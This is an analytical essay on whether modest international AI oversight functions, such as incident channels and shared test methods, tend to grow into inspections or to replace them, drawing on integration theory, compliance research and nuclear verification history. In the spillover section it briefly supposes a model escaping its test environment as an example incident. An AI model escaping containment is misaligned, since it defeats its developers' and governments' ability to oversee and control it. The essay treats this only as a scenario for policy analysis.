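# Whether modest international AI functions lead to intrusive ones

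## The question and the AI oversight functions it concerns

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from modest tasks to intrusive ones. States can write a scientific report together, set up a hotline to warn one another about accidents, or share methods for testing new models. They can also go much further and let foreign inspectors into laboratories and data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run AI systems. A government that eventually wants such inspections must decide now whether to start with a shared report and a hotline and hope that inspections grow out of them, or to hold out for inspections because the smaller steps might be all it ever gets.

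In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, and analysts differed on how much further cooperation could follow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of that autumn's summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

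A low-intrusion function is an international task that needs only what states choose to share. An intrusive function gives outsiders access that a state or company would otherwise refuse. The gradual-growth view is that low-intrusion functions make states more likely to accept intrusive ones later, while the substitution view is that they become established and make this less likely. The dispute mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

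### Seven functions, from the least to the most intrusive

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to sort the tasks. It lists eight functions that international bodies might perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computing power. Under one of the eight, monitoring compliance, it describes a scale of intrusiveness that runs from self-reporting to inspection of large data centres. Bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and checks whether countries adopt them, fall in between. Extending this scale down to scientific assessment and up to the power to stop a project gives seven functions.

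1. Scientific assessment. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first global assessment in July 2026. Anyone can read such a report, and its authors need only published research and whatever companies offer them. A recent assessment by the UN's climate panel, Ho and colleagues noted, drew on 14,000 scientific papers; research on the risks of advanced AI was much thinner.

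2. Incident reporting. Through the US-China channel, each government would see only what the other chose to tell it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both would first need domestic rules obliging their own companies to report serious incidents. A company could therefore face compulsion at home while its government faced none abroad. Public statements leave open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

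3. Shared test methods. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The words come from Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet. Each side would learn how the other looks for danger. Neither would have to reveal what its tests had found.

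4. Joint testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the laboratories, as Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, described. Suppose the two ran the same tests together on an unreleased model. Officials of a foreign government would then see what the model can do before the public does, including how well it helps an attacker break into computers.

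5. Compulsory disclosure. A treaty might oblige developers to register every training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a certain size. The international register would show who was training a model, where, and with how much computing power. It would still depend on the developer's own account.

6. On-site inspection. Inspectors from an international body could enter a data centre, count the chips and compare the computing records with what the company had declared. They might see things that nobody had chosen to show them. As of July 2026, Accascina wrote, no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work.

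7. Power to halt. In May 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced systems, require audits and restrict deployment, as told in Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*. The working example so far is national. In 2026 the US government took the most capable model of Anthropic, an American AI company, offline for everyone through an export-control suspension. Two weeks later it let roughly a hundred American institutions have it. An international body with this power would need to see enough of a system to judge its danger, and could overrule the developer's own government.

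Intrusiveness depends on how much outsiders see and whether the state or company can refuse. A voluntary joint test can reveal more about a model than a compulsory register does, but the laboratory can call off the test. The line between low-intrusion and intrusive functions therefore falls after joint testing, at the point where the state or company can no longer refuse.

Most existing AI initiatives are on the voluntary side of that line. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes many current initiatives as relying on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The UN AI Advisory Body expected the easier functions to come first. In its *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, from December 2023, it allowed 6 to 12 months to establish scientific assessment, 12 to 24 months for standard-setting, and 36 months for enforcement,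 for emergency measures such as off-switches, and for monitoring and verification (checking that a party keeps a rule by using evidence, not just its word). In its final report, published in September 2024, the body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, but wrote that the case for an agency with verification and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far".

Whether a task is worth doing internationally is a separate question from how intrusive it is. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) examined nine policy areas, asking whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape rules by moving, whether some states lack the capacity to govern AI alone, and whether national rules need to fit together. They found strong benefits from international work on incident monitoring, which can be quite mild, and on oversight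 of companies that supply computing power, which would be very intrusive in a strict form. The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution and data privacy.

Ho and colleagues had earlier matched functions to purposes. They marked monitoring compliance and controlling inputs as relevant to managing geopolitical risk, and consensus-building and standard-setting as not relevant. If they were right, a scientific report and common standards would do little about an AI race between states unless they led to inspection, however useful they were for safety within each country.

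### Why inspection is costly to states

Military secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The United Nations advisers pointed out that civilian aviation and shipping are fairly easy to separate from their military counterparts, but general-purpose AI is not. An inspector checking compliance with a safety rule may learn what a rival's armed forces can do. Ho and colleagues expected states to fear this. They suggested that information-security protocols could ease some of the fear, and that automated monitoring might one day allow close inspection of large training runs without exposing secrets. Neither had a track record in AI when they wrote.

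Companies also have secrets to protect, and some already restrict outside access to their models so that competitors cannot imitate them. Inspection goes deeper than ordinary access because it may expose training methods, which an inspector would still know after the inspection ended.

An international body with the power to halt would also require governments to share control over domestic firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a tension between controlling advanced AI and respecting national sovereignty, and argues that American effort is better spent on domestic governance that other countries could later adopt. When Anthropic's model was suspended, the White House alone decided who could use the system and when. Under such an international body, other states would have a say in that decision.

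These burdens fall unevenly. A country with no frontier laboratory gives up little by agreeing to inspections and gains some assurance about everyone else's systems. The United States and China would bear most of the burden, so even if many other countries are willing to sign, inspections may not reach the main frontier laboratories. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive, and noted that states had often failed to negotiate any verification, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

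### What "leads to" has to mean

A modest function builds toward an intrusive one only if

P(intrusive | modest) > P(intrusive | no modest function)

The left side is the chance that states accept an intrusive function when they have set up a modest one, and the right side is the chance that they accept it when they have not. Both sides have to refer to the same states in the same circumstances over the same period, with only the modest function different. Nobody can observe both, because Washington and Beijing, for example, either run an incident channel or do not, so one side is always an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

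Suppose two rivals without an incident channel have a 10 percent chance of accepting data-centre inspections within fifteen years. The channel helps if it raises that chance to 15 percent, makes no difference if the chance stays at 10 percent, and hinders if it lowers the chance to 6 percent. The size of the change matters as well as its direction. A rise from 1 to 2 percent would support the gradual-growth view but leave inspection very unlikely. A channel that makes no difference to inspection may still be worth having for the warnings it carries.

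Much depends on what governments would do without the modest function. If they would put the same effort into negotiating inspections, the right side of the inequality could be fairly high. If they would do nothing, it is probably close to zero, and a hotline would displace little.

Counting the historical cases in which inspection followed reporting would not by itself show that reporting led to inspection, because states on good terms tend to adopt both. Suppose there are 200 pairs of states, half on good terms and half on bad. Most of the friendly pairs set up incident reporting, and few of the hostile pairs do. Half of the friendly pairs later accept inspection, as do 5 percent of the hostile ones, whether or not they set up reporting.

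| Relations | With reporting: pairs that later accept inspection | Without reporting: pairs that later accept inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Bad | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All pairs | 41 of 100 (41%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Reporting makes no difference to the chance of inspection within each row above the bottom one, yet in the bottom row it appears to nearly triple that chance. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here good relations, drives both reporting and inspection. Confounding can even hide harm. If reporting cut the rate among friendly pairs from 50 to 40 percent, 32 of the 80 would accept inspection. The bottom row would then show 33 percent with reporting and 14 percent without, so reporting would still appear to make inspection more likely.

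The state of relations matters for AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Such suspicion would hinder both reporting and inspection schemes.

Confounding can also make a hotline seem to prevent inspection. Rivals may settle for a hotline because they cannot agree on inspection, which is close to McGuire's reading of the US-China talks. Countries with hotlines would then have few inspections because of hostility that predated the hotline. The order of events is also weak evidence, since states can usually agree on modest functions sooner than on intrusive ones, whether or not the first affect the second. Better evidence would come from comparing states in similar circumstances,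 or from tracing whether negotiators of a later inspection agreement relied on the staff, definitions or trust that an earlier arrangement had produced.

### The nuclear comparison

The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system for checking that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. It appeals as a model because, as Wasil (2024) explained in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, most international scientific bodies mainly do research, while the IAEA sets standards, sends inspectors and runs a centre that spreads information in a nuclear emergency. It therefore combines modest and intrusive functions, and its inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was still making the comparison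 in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" for AI, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). The comparison is loose, however, and the agency itself cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. Enforcement depends on the UN Security Council and the major powers. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the United Nations advisers expected weapons that use AI to be neither.

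## The case that assessment and reporting lead to inspection

The idea that modest cooperation can grow into something more demanding is older than the IAEA. The political theorist David Mitrany set out an influential early version in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He wanted states to set up a separate agency for each practical need, such as shipping or aviation, and to let each one operate across borders as far as its work required. The agencies were eventually to replace the system of territorial states, according to *International functionalism and democracy*, an article on his legacy.

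Political scientists call this approach functionalism, because the task determines the institution's form and powers. By this reasoning, a body that warns governments about AI accidents should get whatever access it needs to warn them accurately. It would never inspect anyone if companies' own reports were good enough, but if those reports were repeatedly incomplete, it would clearly need inspectors. Mitrany assumed that technical experts could settle such matters without political dispute, which several critics have found naive.

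Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, kept Mitrany's idea of growth from practical tasks but paid more attention to who would push for it. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had created a common market for coal and steel in 1952. Mitrany had counted on popular support and set no territorial limit, but Haas concentrated on elites within one region (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009, *Neofunctionalism*). He expected interest groups and the new institution's own officials to press for more.

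Haas used the term spillover to describe how cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on connected tasks. Later writers distinguished three sources of this pressure. Functional spillover comes from the tasks themselves. For example, a common market in coal and steel works badly unless governments also coordinate the transport of raw materials. Political spillover comes from firms, unions, parties and civil servants who start to look to the joint body for solutions. Cultivated spillover comes from the joint body's staff, who broker deals between governments and want a larger role.

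Events in Europe at first went as Haas expected. By 1958 the same six countries had added the European Economic Community and Euratom, a joint body for atomic energy. Niemann and Schmitter give a later example of strong functional pressure. European governments wanted to let people move freely across their internal borders, but were unwilling to give up checks there without equivalent protection at the outer border, so they came to see common rules on visas and asylum as necessary too.

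An AI incident channel could create similar pressure. Suppose Washington warns Beijing that a model has escaped its test environment, and Beijing asks whether copies are running elsewhere. Washington can answer only if it knows what its companies are running, and Beijing needs some way to check the answer before relying on it. The pressure becomes strong if both governments care enough about the warning to want it verified.

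### Soft law as a first agreement

Haas mainly studied how institutions grow once they exist. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, looked at why states so often start with weak ones. Hard law, in their terms, is precise and binding, and it gives a third party some authority over how states apply it. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these ways. A voluntary incident channel, in which each government decides for itself what counts as serious, would be weaker in all three. States can usually reach a soft agreement sooner and give up less sovereignty for it. They can also learn from running it before committing further.

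Abbott and Snidal saw soft law as more than a stage on the way to hard law. They argued that different forms of law suit different circumstances and that states often prefer the softer ones. States that try a modest arrangement may learn that they need a stronger one or that the modest one is enough.

Some binding rules on AI began as voluntary texts. Marco Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. He finds a similar path behind the Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024 after years of consultation and non-binding drafts. These examples give only limited support to the idea that inspection will follow, because a binding rule can still rely entirely on what companies report. The EU also had an existing legislature to pass the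 AI Act, while the United States and China share none.

### The chain from a shared report to an inspection

For AI, the gradual-growth view depends on a sequence in which each step makes the next more likely. A shared assessment leads to an agreed description of the risk, and then to common measures of it. Work on those measures brings officials into regular contact. That contact helps create domestic supporters, who make it easier to go further.

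A shared assessment becomes an agreed description only if governments accept its findings and mean the same thing by them. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns that they may not. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", a phrase that can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology industry and national security from foreign threats. Two governments could therefore sign the same statement and mean different things by it. An inspector would need a definition exact enough to decide whether it covers a particular model.

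Governments that agree on a danger then need a common way to measure it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) thinks that shared approaches to testing could be among the most valuable results of talks between the two countries. He also notes that a method for detecting a dangerous capability can be close to a method for building it. He thinks a country should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Agreement on a danger will lead to shared tests only if enough techniques have such a favourable balance. Shared tests matter a great deal for inspection, because inspectors could later use a test that both countries already run at home.

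Joint work on tests would bring officials into regular contact. Leon Lindberg, who developed the theory alongside Haas, observed this in the European Community's working groups, where thousands of national officials met frequently and, he argued, became more inclined to seek joint solutions. But each side has to send the right people. At an American-Chinese meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the discussion turned to politics and trade.

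The contacts also have to survive a crisis. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis telephone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

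Haas gave great weight to domestic supporters. In Europe they were the industrialists, dealers and unions who wanted the new rules to cover neighbouring parts of the economy. For AI they might be testing institutes that would gain work from inspections, or laboratories that already pay for safety and want proof that foreign competitors do the same. These supporters have to want inspection itself, since a laboratory that likes shared test methods because they add little burden might lobby against going further. They also need a government that listens to them, and in China they would probably have to come largely from within the party and the state.

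The final link in the argument is that reporting and shared testing reduce what a government would lose by accepting inspection. A government accepts inspection if it expects to gain more than it loses in secrecy, money and sovereignty. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a government would lose 100 and gain 60. After ten years of reporting and shared testing, the loss has fallen to 80, and the government still refuses. A serious accident then raises the gain to 90, and the government accepts. It would have refused if the loss were still 100. Modest functions could therefore have no visible effect on inspection for years and still determine whether a government accepts it after an accident.

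Moderate doubt about each transition leads to large doubt about the whole sequence. If each of the five transitions has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole sequence has about a 33 percent chance. At 60 percent each, the chance is about 8 percent. The real sequence is less rigid, since a hotline can bring officials into contact without any shared test, and an accident can create supporters on its own.

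### Growth by itself and growth by design

Haas originally thought spillover was more or less automatic. He predicted that a European political community would emerge before the end of the twelve-year transitional period in the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty of the European Economic Community, but it did not.

Governments can instead write the first agreement with later additions in mind. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims, regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols, which contain the specific duties. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. Negotiators who later want a stricter rule already have a forum and a procedure for adding it, though each state can still refuse to join the new protocol.

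Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposed two ways to prepare for checking how companies and governments train models on large numbers of specialised chips. Researchers should develop affordable ways to check the chips without exposing their users' secrets. Meanwhile, states should build an initial, incomplete verification system, with legal powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Running this system would also let companies and governments find out, while the stakes were low, whether the checks were as costly as they feared.

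The proposal draws on three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and the test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system followed weaker ones. Checks against the spread of weapons expanded from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first arms limits largely by satellite, and later inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles, then long-range ones. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest systems, though some of the weaker ones had missed serious violations.

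These precedents are better evidence for starting with limited inspection than for starting with reports. Baker's initial system would already involve access to chips, so it would be more intrusive than an incident channel. The satellite case is closer to a low-intrusion start, but satellites, unlike reports, do not depend on what the other side chooses to share. Baker's list is also drawn from systems that became strong, so it cannot show how many weak systems stayed weak.

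The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how planned growth can stall. A network of about 300 sensor stations already helps to detect nuclear explosions, but the on-site inspections that the treaty would allow have not followed. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and eight had not done so when Baker wrote. Checks did become much stronger after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, and Baker attributes this change to the shock of having failed to detect it. His proposal makes the most sense as preparation for a similar shock.

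Planning for growth also makes the first step harder. A clause that lets an international body acquire inspectors later is a concession, and a government determined never to admit inspectors may refuse to sign it. Negotiators can leave the clause vague, but it will then be less useful when somebody wants to invoke it.

### Advocates in 2026

Kimmel applied the gradual-growth view to US-China relations in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. He did the research as a fellow at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. He proposed a working group between the two countries on one or two narrow subjects, which would start with easy information sharing and build gradually to "genuine technical and political cooperation". The two governments would tell each other about incidents and risks they had observed and the lessons they had drawn. Kimmel thought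 treaties unlikely in the near term but expected these exchanges to provide a foundation for more ambitious arrangements.

He did not name inspection as the end result. He was sceptical of Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries agree to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He wrote that China might see such a deal as a covert attempt to contain it, and that China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control depends on.

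Kimmel polled thirteen people to find out where talks should start. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six work on AI safety in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from different countries. He asked them to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, and for value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

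Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 percent feasible: nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement with China, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. On feasibility and value combined, four topics led:

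- the use of AI models to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

Thirteen people make a very small sample, and Kimmel found them through his professional contacts and some referrals. If one of the seven officials changed a rating by two points, the group's average would move by almost 0.3 points. All seven had worked for the American side, so the poll contains no comparable views from former Chinese officials. The gap between the groups is also hard to interpret, because years of failed talks may have made the officials either realistic or too pessimistic about a new subject.

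The poll measured opinion on whether talks could make progress on each topic, not on whether that progress would lead to anything more intrusive. The case for the ratchet therefore rests on Kimmel's judgement as a diplomat, and the poll helps only with choosing where to begin. Kimmel attributes the high scores for the first three topics on the list partly to the two governments' generally aligned interests there. The governments can work against terrorists who want a pathogen while learning very little about each other's military models, but they would have to learn a good deal more to check a limit on each other's training runs.

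Two proposals from July 2026 would let modest cooperation grow but don't depend on its growing. Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange methods and warnings. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, though he thinks this modest start could lay a more solid foundation for them. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly to exchange information, without bargaining. The experts could eventually discuss red lines and restrictions on releasing models, after gradually building confidence. MacCarthy and Schonander also imagine the talks widening into a global forum that stays "rigidly non-regulatory". Because any regulatory cooperation would be on a separate track, the forum could add members and topics without ever conducting inspections.

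### Hoffmann's objection and the replies

The best-known objection to Haas came from Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard University. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had paralysed the European Community by withdrawing France from its meetings, in the "empty chair" crisis. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, argued that the method had limits which its supporters had overlooked. Governments will enter an uncertain joint process when they expect to gain more than they lose, so a country that loses on one tariff may accept the result because it gains on another. On vital matters, such as foreign policy, national security and the use of force, gains elsewhere do not make up for a loss, and governments prefer to rely on themselves.

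Hoffmann argued that governments become more watchful as integration approaches the heart of their sovereignty. He was answering supporters of integration who had hoped to remove sovereignty gradually, like the leaves of an artichoke. If he was right, resistance rises with each step, and success with a report or hotline is a poor guide to success with inspection. His argument applies especially to AI because an inspection may reveal military capabilities. He also expected disputes over security to spread into ordinary cooperation, much as the dispute over Taiwan later stopped talks on climate. He thought gradual integration would satisfy small powers more easily than large ones, which is discouraging for AI, where the United States and China matter most.

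Haas accepted part of this in an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s, published under *International Integration*. He wrote that joint work on defence and armaments spilled over less readily than common markets did. He thought the best starting task was specific, economically important and impossible to complete without new powers, which made uniform road signs too trivial. Organisations rarely worked well if their members differed greatly in power, economic development and political institutions. A companion article noted that UN bodies such as the Universal Postal Union did technical and specialised work that seldom spread into political areas. A scientific panel on AI could have the same difficulty, since the technical character that makes it acceptable may also keep it away from anything governments dispute.

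Haas also thought that governments might notice where a joint task was taking them and turn back, and he saw little reason to think this less likely than continuing. He allowed that a sudden sense of common danger could break the pattern. NATO's members built joint military commands during the Korean War, although the alliance's chief architects had not intended this in 1948. Security cooperation deepened quickly in that case, but between allies who faced a common enemy. A dangerous AI system could frighten rivals in the same way, but each might fear the other's system more than its own.

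By the mid-1970s Haas had retreated further. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), as quoted in *The Choice for Europe*, he wanted the study of regional integration "subordinated to the study of changing patterns of interdependence". In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he listed three assumptions that no longer fitted what governments did: that integration ends in a definable set of institutions, that states put regional partners ahead of outsiders, and that governments decide in small, disconnected steps. He now saw governments linking issues to avoid piecemeal solutions.

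Gradual growth requires governments to take a small step without bargaining over everything else at once, so issue linkage is a serious problem for it. Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all insist on keeping AI safety talks separate from American export controls on chips. If either government insists on linking the two, even the first exchange of test methods becomes part of a much larger negotiation.

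Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, did not accept that the theory was obsolete. European integration picked up again in the mid-1980s, and in 2004 Haas himself judged that revised versions had revived the theory. Schmitter dropped the assumption that spillover is automatic and treated it as one of several possible outcomes. The table adds a hypothetical AI example to each outcome.

| Outcome | What happens | Possible AI example |
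|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Governments extend cooperation to connected tasks | An incident channel leads to joint rules for chip sales and data centres |
| Build-up | Governments give a body more authority over the same subject | The incident body gains the right to inspect a laboratory after an accident |
| Spill-around | Governments create more specialised bodies and keep control of each | Separate forums cover AI in biology, finance and cyber security, all without inspectors |
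| Muddle-about | Governments try to keep cooperating without changing the institution | Officials keep a little-used hotline open on its original terms |
| Spill-back | Governments withdraw from commitments | One country stops reporting incidents |
| Encapsulation | The arrangement settles into stable self-maintenance | The channel runs smoothly and nobody presses for more |

The step from incident reporting to inspection is closest to build-up, because the subject stays the same while the authority grows. Haas's best-known example, the move from coal and steel to a general common market, was mainly a spread of cooperation to new subjects. Niemann's revision of the theory includes pressure for closer cooperation within a single sector, but officials have to find that pressure compelling before they act on it.

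Schmitter argued that European integration had so far avoided encapsulation because each round of decisions created new imbalances that governments then had to deal with. Opening internal borders, for instance, created a problem at the external ones. An AI hotline may create no such problem, because it can go unused for years without giving either government a practical reason to ask for inspectors.

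## The case that modest arrangements become permanent substitutes

Supporters of the substitution view think a modest arrangement can use up political pressure that might otherwise produce a strict one. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who has attended UN environmental negotiations since 1999, made this argument in The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021). He said governments sometimes create an impressive but empty institution and then use it as an excuse: "We don't need anything else." He thought the UN Forum on Forests and the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord had both served this purpose. The excuse relieves governments of pressure to adopt a meaningful policy and makes their inaction look legitimate.

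### Why states keep most of their promises

One argument for starting small is that states usually do what they have agreed to do. Dimitrov counted about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements. Most states comply with most of them even though violators seldom face any penalty, which he called a puzzle for scholars.

In the early 1990s a group of scholars drew an optimistic conclusion from such findings. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They therefore thought punishment was the wrong response, and that consultation, technical help and more openness about what each state was doing would work better. If they are right, an AI agreement could achieve a lot through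 reporting and discussion alone.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to violate. The paper compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and hears few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

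Downs and his co-authors measured a treaty's "depth of cooperation" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that lets every state carry on as planned has almost no depth, even if they all comply fully.

Several famous agreements look shallow by this measure. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. The next agreement, SALT II, would have let the two countries' stocks of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both had planned. Downs and colleagues also cited economists who thought the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer mostly formalized cuts that polluters were already willing to make. That makes the ozone treaties a weaker example of growth by design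 than they first appear.

A similar problem would affect any early success with AI incident reports. A company that already investigates its serious accidents gives up little by sending its government a summary. Ten years of perfect reporting would show that summaries are easy to provide, but would offer very little evidence about whether the same company would let foreign officials read its training records.

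Some arms treaties fit the argument less well. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, yet neither provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because they are measured against the plans of a Soviet political system that soon disappeared. This reply is weaker for the intermediate-range treaty, which the two countries signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Both treaties included on-site inspections, so they suggest that rivals can sometimes make deep cuts without formal penalties if each can check what the other is doing.

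### How much policing a promise needs

Deep agreements are harder to police because a state has more to gain by breaking them. Suppose a state that breaks a promise keeps what it gains even if others catch it, since it cannot unlearn what a secret training run has taught it. Breaking the promise does not pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

A state might gain 1 unit by failing to report an incident, because it avoids embarrassment, and 50 units by secretly continuing a banned training run. If the penalty for either offence is 100 units, a detection chance of just over 1 percent is enough to deter the state from hiding the incident, but deterring the secret training run requires a chance of more than 50 percent.

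| Penalty | Detection needed to deter a missing report (gain of 1) | Detection needed to deter a secret training run (gain of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 1% | More than 50% |
| 60 | More than 1.7% | More than 83% |
| 10 | More than 10% | No chance of detection is enough |

The bottom row is the most worrying for AI. Public criticism might amount to a penalty of 10, which is enough to get states to file honest reports if others have a modest chance of noticing a missing one. The same penalty would not stop the secret training run even if every government were certain to find out. A voluntary reporting scheme would also be unlikely to detect the run, because the state conducting it would be writing the report.

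Downs and colleagues made the same point with a model of two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff. The countries agree to lower their tariffs, and each threatens to raise its own again for a while if the other cheats. Threatening a punishment of two periods was enough to support a 5 percent cut. Even threatening to end cooperation forever could support a cut of at most about 37 percent, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries care about the future. More generally, the temptation to cheat grew faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepened, so deeper cuts needed longer punishments.

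Chayes and Chayes argued that openness could deter cheating without any sanctions, because a state expects to gain less from a violation it thinks others will discover. In the AI example, suppose discovery cancels the whole gain of 50 but brings no further penalty. With a 90 percent chance of detection, cheating still has an expected gain of 5. Openness alone therefore deters cheating only if detection is certain or the state loses something else by cheating, such as the other side's continued restraint.

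Oil pollution at sea shows how much the penalty can matter. From 1954 to 1978, an international body limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but they discharged three to thirty times the limits. New rules then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

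This history also counts against a strong form of the substitution view. The weak limits lasted 24 years but did not stop governments from adopting strict rules through the same organisation. Trade rules followed a similar course. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade authorised sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

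Downs and colleagues did not claim that shallow agreements become substitutes for deeper ones. They saw nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves and expected much cooperation to begin with them. They also thought that new technology, changing prices and new ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Their argument removes one reason to expect that a successful hotline will lead to inspection. To conclude that the hotline makes inspection less likely, one must also explain how it would hinder inspection.

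### How a modest arrangement can get in the way

One reason modest arrangements may become permanent substitutes is that leaders get political credit for them. A president who announces an incident channel gets attention at once, and few voters can tell whether the channel would reveal a hidden training run. Inspections would impose costs on domestic companies and cause disputes over secrets, often after the president has left office. The modest arrangement is therefore attractive even to a leader who doubts its value. Kimmel reported that both Washington and Beijing may want talks that change nothing.

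Downs and colleagues described a related problem in trade, where leaders want penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them protect a domestic industry when it offers enough political support. They may therefore prefer a weak agreement even if their citizens would be better off with a strong one. An AI agreement could create the same temptation for a leader who wanted to keep the option of helping a national laboratory catch up.

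Wide membership can also make a modest body hard to strengthen, particularly if every decision needs consensus. Dimitrov recalled a meeting in Valencia in 2007 at which governments negotiated the final text of a report by the UN's climate panel. Scientists had prepared the first global map of how climate change would affect water supplies. Saudi Arabia objected that the map did not match what Saudi scientists expected for their region. After a day and a half of separate negotiations, the Saudi delegation still objected, and the report did not include the map.

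If one government can remove a map from a scientific assessment, one could presumably use the same rule to stop an AI panel from acquiring inspectors. A veto doesn't always succeed. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the other countries adopted a set of agreements despite Bolivia's attempt to block them. But an AI body would find it much harder to sideline the United States or China.

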